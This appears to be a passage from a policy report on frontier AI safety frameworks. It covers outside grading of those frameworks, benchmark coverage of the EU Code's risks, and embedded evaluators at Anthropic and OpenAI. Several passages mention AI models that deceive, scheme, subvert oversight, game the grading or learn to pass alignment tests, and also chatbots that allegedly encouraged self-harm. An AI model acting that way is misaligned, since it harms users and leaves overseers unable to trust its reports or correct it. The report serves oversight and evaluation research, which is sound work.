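Stelling and colleagues judged whether a framework contains a threshold, not whether the threshold is set at a sensible level. A company could therefore score well with a precise threshold that no model is likely to reach. They read only the frameworks, so a company with good private practices and a short document would score badly. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

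The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, bases its grades on much more than companies' frameworks. Seven outside experts assessed nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, ranging from test results to whistleblower protections. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also found that thresholds were rarely quantitative and that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review.

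News coverage focused on the reviewers' finding that four leading companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

The two sets of grades are not fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks, although the institute's own reviewers assigned the grades. The two groups' agreement that thresholds are vague is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

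### How neutral the graders are

A ranking depends on what the grader decides to count. Stelling and colleagues gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. If governance were left out, OpenAI would average about 33% and overtake Anthropic at 29%. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, would fall from third place to fifth. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. There is no sign that this affected the scores, but a company helped by its grader has an obvious advantage in knowing what the grader values.

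The criteria also favor coverage of certain hazards. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a framework cover CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Cohere came last, partly because its framework has little on most of these hazards, but it is one of the few companies whose framework covers discriminatory results from ordinary use.

The Future of Life Institute has its own policy goals. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, which the institute lists among its own projects, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company that opposes such a ban can therefore lose credit for a policy opinion. According to its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, the institute also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation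 in February 2026. Its president, Max Tegmark, and four of the seven reviewers signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

That indicator is only one of 37, and the reviewers decide how much weight to give each. Both organizations publish their evidence, so readers who disagree with the criteria can apply their own. Their specific findings, such as the lack of numerical thresholds, are more reliable than their rankings because anyone can check them against the companies' documents.

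### Harms missing from the lists

One of the institute's reviewers criticized companies for an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and called their focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm. The reviewers also cited reports that xAI's Grok had generated sexual images of children on a large scale. Every leading framework covers AI-assisted biological attacks, although no such attack is known to have killed anyone. A legal threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident would not cover deaths spread across many separate conversations.

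Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, makes a similar argument about racism. For instance, researchers have documented a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. Yet most safety frameworks have no threshold that requires action if a model systematically disadvantages Black people in housing, employment or criminal justice. Silva argues that the usual definition of safety determines whose harm is treated as a catastrophe and whose is treated only as bias. The frameworks then influence which tests researchers build, and the tests influence which research gets funding.

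To measure this, Silva used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten major conferences. Safety research grew from about 35 papers (0.5%) in 2020 to about 1,300 (6.4%) in 2025, overtaking research on AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

The sorting rules partly explain that result. Silva allowed each paper only one main class and defined ethics to include discrimination and safety to include misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, so a paper mainly about racial bias would usually count as ethics. Silva could reply that the field uses these definitions and that this is the problem. The growth of safety research does not by itself show that it took money or attention from work on discrimination.

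Silva also found that about 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, a result that depends less on the definitions. Researchers, however, discovered many racial harms by studying systems in use. Automated tests can easily miss a harm that appears only when a hospital or an employer starts to rely on the model.

Raman and colleagues came to share some of these concerns. Their first draft, in November 2024, defined intolerable risks of malicious use by what a model could do. After workshops and comments, they widened the scope to include slower harms such as job losses and large-scale discrimination, arguing that a narrow focus on advanced capabilities lets companies avoid responsibility for such harms. Their eight categories still omit surveillance, but the Global Call's examples include a ban on using AI for mass surveillance.

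### The case for a narrow list

One reply is that the worst harms should come first. Silva quotes Tegmark's argument that other issues would cease to matter if humanity went extinct. This is a reason to prioritize catastrophic risks, but it does not show that companies cannot also work on other harms.

A better reply is that capability thresholds don't suit every risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, treats safety frameworks as suited to certain risks with a credible pathway to harm, and notes that they put less emphasis on others, such as surveillance and intimate images made without consent. A threshold for biological weapons makes sense because a weak model gives little help and a much stronger one might give a lot, so the developer can prepare for the change. Discrimination doesn't start at a particular level of capability, since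 a weak model can discriminate and a more capable one may discriminate less. If a threshold already applied to almost every model, it would not help a developer identify which new model needed extra protection.

This is a good reason not to force every harm into a capability threshold, but frameworks still need some trigger for action. According to Silva, NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review such cases. The trigger is a result rather than a capability. Bans on particular uses can likewise cover surveillance and sexual images of children without anyone having to decide how capable a model is.

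*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes risk thresholds as a more principled but harder-to-use alternative to capability thresholds. Risk thresholds should be easier to use for common harms than for rare disasters, because an auditor can measure, for example, how often a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants from different groups. It may therefore be easier to set an acceptable level for the harms missing from the frameworks than for those companies already track.

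### Money, access and influence

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that bodies funded almost entirely by leading developers are not necessarily independent. They compare AI with food and medicine, where governments do not let manufacturers alone decide what is safe. A grants program at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center, supported their own work on thresholds, rather than an AI company. That removes one conflict of interest, although any funder can influence which questions researchers study.

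Groups that don't work with developers usually have less information. The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public documents and could not verify what companies told it. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, but xAI, which had answered for earlier editions, did not. Evaluators who work with developers see more, but the institute's reviewers warned that payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited the independence of some outside tests. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read included a promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

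SaferAI helped G42 with its framework, a clear case of an outside group shaping a company's rules. Outside groups have also borrowed from companies. Raman and colleagues matched their 25-point line to a "Yellow Line" that Anthropic had already used, although they were stricter about what counted as intolerable. The Future of Life Institute (2025) modeled its proposed government risk tiers partly on Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Companies were the first to write detailed thresholds, so even their critics often start from the companies' terms.

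Outside groups' influence on legislation is harder to trace. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU AI Act through the European Parliament, both signed the Global Call. Their signatures show sympathy for red lines, but neither law came from the campaign. Rights groups failed to keep discrimination on the EU Code's list of risks that companies must assess. They had more success with children's safety. Legislators banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, although the groups' joint letter may not be what persuaded them.

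## Who settles disputes, and how definitions decide which tests are run

In the disputes of 2025 and 2026, whoever wrote the definition of a dangerous model usually also decided whether a model met it. Critics could object but rarely reverse the decision.

| Case | Who wrote the definition | Who judged whether a model met it | Who could overrule that judgment | Were the reasons public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
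| Biological thresholds | Each developer | The developer | Nobody outside in 2025; the European Commission since August 2026 | Mostly, with redactions |
| OpenAI's removal of persuasion | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nobody, although the EU Code makes OpenAI assess manipulation separately | Yes, briefly |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | OpenAI | A court, if California's Attorney General sued | Yes |
| US cyber threshold | NSA director | NSA director, on the usual reading of the order | The president; developers have no formal appeal | No |
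| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody, in advance | Commerce Department | The president, or a court on narrow grounds | Only in part |
| Kimi K3 | Nobody | Nobody; two government institutes published measurements without a verdict | Not applicable | Yes |
| EU Code | Independent experts (the risks); each company (the tiers) | The company | The Commission, then the EU's Court of Justice | Summaries at most |
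| Grades from outside groups | The groups | Their reviewers | Nobody, but the grades have no legal force | Yes |

The Midas Project, Mowshowitz and SaferAI could criticize the companies' decisions in detail because the companies had published so much of their reasoning, but none of them could change a classification. The Commerce Department forced two models offline within hours and never published the standard it had applied. The EU comes closest to combining power with written rules, since the Commission has to work within a law and a company can appeal. However, the Commission has not yet overruled a company's tiers.

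Most of the disputes ended without a ruling, which favors whoever controls the model. That is why OpenAI's interpretation of its own misalignment line still stands. The Fable case is the clearest example of an outside body reversing a release, and it ended with a new filter and a list of promises instead of an agreed threshold. Customers have also had some influence over safeguards. After scientists complained, Anthropic removed most of its blocks on biology requests but did not change its thresholds.

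### From a hazard category to a published result

Companies and officials who define danger for themselves may also determine what anyone finds out about it. A definition can affect each step of testing, from the hazard category through the threat model, evidence and test to the published result. An early choice can rule out a test before anyone has considered it. If a threshold covers only experts, for example, a company has no reason to run a laboratory trial with novices.

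The effect of definitions is easiest to see in the results companies publish. OpenAI stopped including persuasion ratings in its system cards as soon as it dropped the category, and Google DeepMind published its first verdict on manipulation two months after adding a category for it.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research illustrates the earlier steps, because METR has seen some of the company's private evidence. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too small a sample, overly coarse answer options and poor framing. It added that its own earlier research had found people's answers to such questions unreliable. Anthropic had also counted one missing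 answer as a "no".

METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic's threat model overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A bigger survey about full automation would not have fixed this. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the AI model.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based evaluations had saturated by August, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic kept its risk rating at "low" but was less confident in it. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR disagreed with Anthropic about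 the company's early-warning threshold, which it thought those models might plausibly have crossed already.

### What 194,955 benchmark questions cover

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured how well common benchmarks cover the risks in the EU Code. They searched the public documents of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for the benchmarks the companies used, and chose five that seemed relevant to the Code. They added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether a newer test written by experts would do better. The six contain 194,955 questions, most of them from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects.

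Prandi and colleagues then used a language model to sort every question by the abilities and tendencies that the Code tells developers to consider. They picked the model by comparing three candidates with human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

| Ability named in the Code | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Hacking | 31 |
| Helping with CBRN weapons | 17 |
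| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

By contrast, 104,640 questions tested whether a model makes things up and 56,249 tested for discriminatory bias. No question tested whether AI systems would collude or come into conflict with each other.

The exact counts are less reliable than they look. Only about one question in 6,300 concerned hacking, so the sample of 597 probably contained none, and comparing the model with human experts on that sample is weak evidence of how well it recognizes such questions. MMLU's total of 115,700 also seems to include about 100,000 practice questions that do not count toward a model's score. Neither problem changes the broad picture. Even if the model had missed half the hacking questions, there would still be only 62.

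The choice of benchmarks matters more. Prandi and colleagues left out the specialized tests that companies use for dangerous abilities, such as hacking simulated networks. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI use a set of biology tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, but did not count them. So developers do test for weapons and hacking, but not with general benchmarks. A company that sent the AI Office only its scores on the six benchmarks would give it almost no evidence about three of the Code's four required risks.

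All six benchmarks are older than the Code, so the study cannot show whether the Code has changed what people test. To find out, someone would have to repeat the count with tests written since July 2025 and include the specialized ones. No such study seems to have come out by early December 2026.

### Whether a test measures what the definition names

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Prandi and colleagues' figures for harmful manipulation, the fourth required risk, show how easily a test can fail to do this. The Code does not specify which abilities belong to which risk, so they made their own mapping. Under that mapping, 88.2% of all the questions were relevant to harmful manipulation, compared with 1.7% for CBRN weapons, 0.8% for cyber offense and 0.4% for loss of control.

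Only 642 of the 171,846 questions behind that 88.2% were about persuading or deceiving anyone, even though the figure makes manipulation look like the best-tested risk by far. Most of the other questions tested for factual errors or social bias, and a wrong answer to an MMLU exam question counted as a made-up fact.

A test that treats wrong answers as a sign of manipulation risk could rank models in the wrong order. If one model gets 90% of the exam questions right and another gets 60%, the test would rate the second as more dangerous. But the first could easily be the better manipulator, because it has more facts to argue with, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that models became more persuasive largely by making better use of information. A company could therefore report thousands of results under "harmful manipulation" without learning whether its model can manipulate people.

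### The UK institute before and after its change of name

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. If definitions determine which tests are run, the institute's published work should have changed, but the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said at the time that its work would stay the same.

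Some of the institute's earlier work concerned bias. In early findings from February 2024, it reported that an image generator had produced racially biased pictures. But its larger evaluations that year were already close to its later remit. In May 2024 it published results from testing five models on chemistry, biology, hacking, acting as agents and resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. The joint British and American tests of OpenAI's o1 that December covered similar areas.

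Since the change, the institute's best-known evaluations have been about hacking and safeguards. They include the bypasses it developed for GPT-5.3-Codex and Fable 5 and its tests of Mythos and Kimi K3. It doesn't seem to have published another evaluation of bias. Persuasion was not one of the priorities the government had named, but the institute's researchers helped run the largest study of political persuasion in 2025. That December, the institute also reported on people's emotional reliance on AI.

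The new remit seems to have ended a small line of work and otherwise confirmed what the institute was doing. The persuasion study is weak evidence that researchers could still choose their subjects, because they may have planned it before the change. The institute also does much of its testing privately, and those tests may have changed more than its publications did. In its public work, though, the institute tested the same hazards most in 2026 as in 2024.

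### Other reasons for running a test

Cost and time explain some of the pattern. Of the 23 benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues found in the five companies' documents, MMLU was the only one that all five used. It is cheap to run on every new model and lets a company compare its score with those of other companies, whereas a laboratory trial with novices takes months. Developers would probably run far more question sets than trials whatever their thresholds covered.

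Sometimes the tests shape the definition. OpenAI tracks only harms that it can measure, and CAISI's mandate is limited to "demonstrable" risks, so a hazard that nobody knows how to test may never get a threshold. A company can also change a threshold because of a test result. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously risky but technically under the threshold, so in both cases their overall impression of the model would matter more than the threshold's wording.

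Organizations that define dangerous capabilities differently also use the same evaluators. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments from GPT-4 and an early Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, including several Chinese models that METR tested without any help from the developers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and the American and British institutes as its outside testers. Most of these organizations also test Anthropic's models, using many of the same methods. Two companies with different thresholds can therefore end up with similar evidence.

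An outside evaluator can also look for things that a company's definition leaves out. OpenAI lets outside teams apply their own methods and uses the results to supplement the tests its framework requires. For GPT-5, those teams examined deception, attempts to subvert oversight, and scheming (secretly working against the developer), none of which is a tracked category at OpenAI.

The evidence therefore supports only a weaker version of the claim. Definitions strongly affect which results a company publishes and what it has to do about them, but have less effect on which tests exist. Who writes the definition matters most when the writer has secret information, as the National Nuclear Security Administration does about nuclear weapons.

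### What embedded assessors may question

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

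Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun hosting independent evaluators, starting with a team of six from METR. They have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

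METR had worked under tighter terms before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic thinks evaluators should neither own shares in the company they assess nor depend on it financially. METR, which takes no payment for its assessments, meets that standard more clearly than Accenture does. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026), which gives Accenture a commercial reason to keep the partnership going. Anthropic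 acknowledged in the same announcement that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

The four assessors OpenAI announced on November 16 have narrower assignments, as the agreements and the passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show.

| Assessor | What it examines | A notable limit |
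|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training that rewards success | The first phase covers only that run |
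| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game the grading | Cannot publish results for models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks there, starting in early December. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce agrees about its own access, which its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes as not comparable to an employee's.

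OpenAI does not appear to have asked its assessors to review its thresholds for biological weapons or cyberattack. It says the first assessments are about alignment and safeguards. Transluce comes closest to examining a definition, because it will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's tests as well as the results. It could find, for example, that a test for deception measures deception poorly. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce needs to show this, but Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will also give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

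METR has gone further at Anthropic. In 2025 it saw the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4 was below the company's autonomy threshold. By November 2026 it had publicly questioned both the threat model for automated research and Anthropic's position relative to the early-warning threshold. So an assessor can dispute a threshold as well as a result, but Anthropic still decides whether to change either.

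Readers also have trouble judging who is right. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because that evidence might help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to read it. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment much as they would otherwise rely on Anthropic's.

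Specialists disagree about how much freedom assessors should have. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors verify or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer. Each assessment would then have a clear question, but the developer would choose it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors define their own measures and criteria and protect the construct validity of the tests. Auditors would also examine harms such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, which the main company frameworks leave out.

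Either approach needs something definite to check. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure loss-of-control risk, and that companies do not make standardized claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but she points out that training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Auditors with the freedom Brundage and colleagues recommend would have to develop much of the method themselves.
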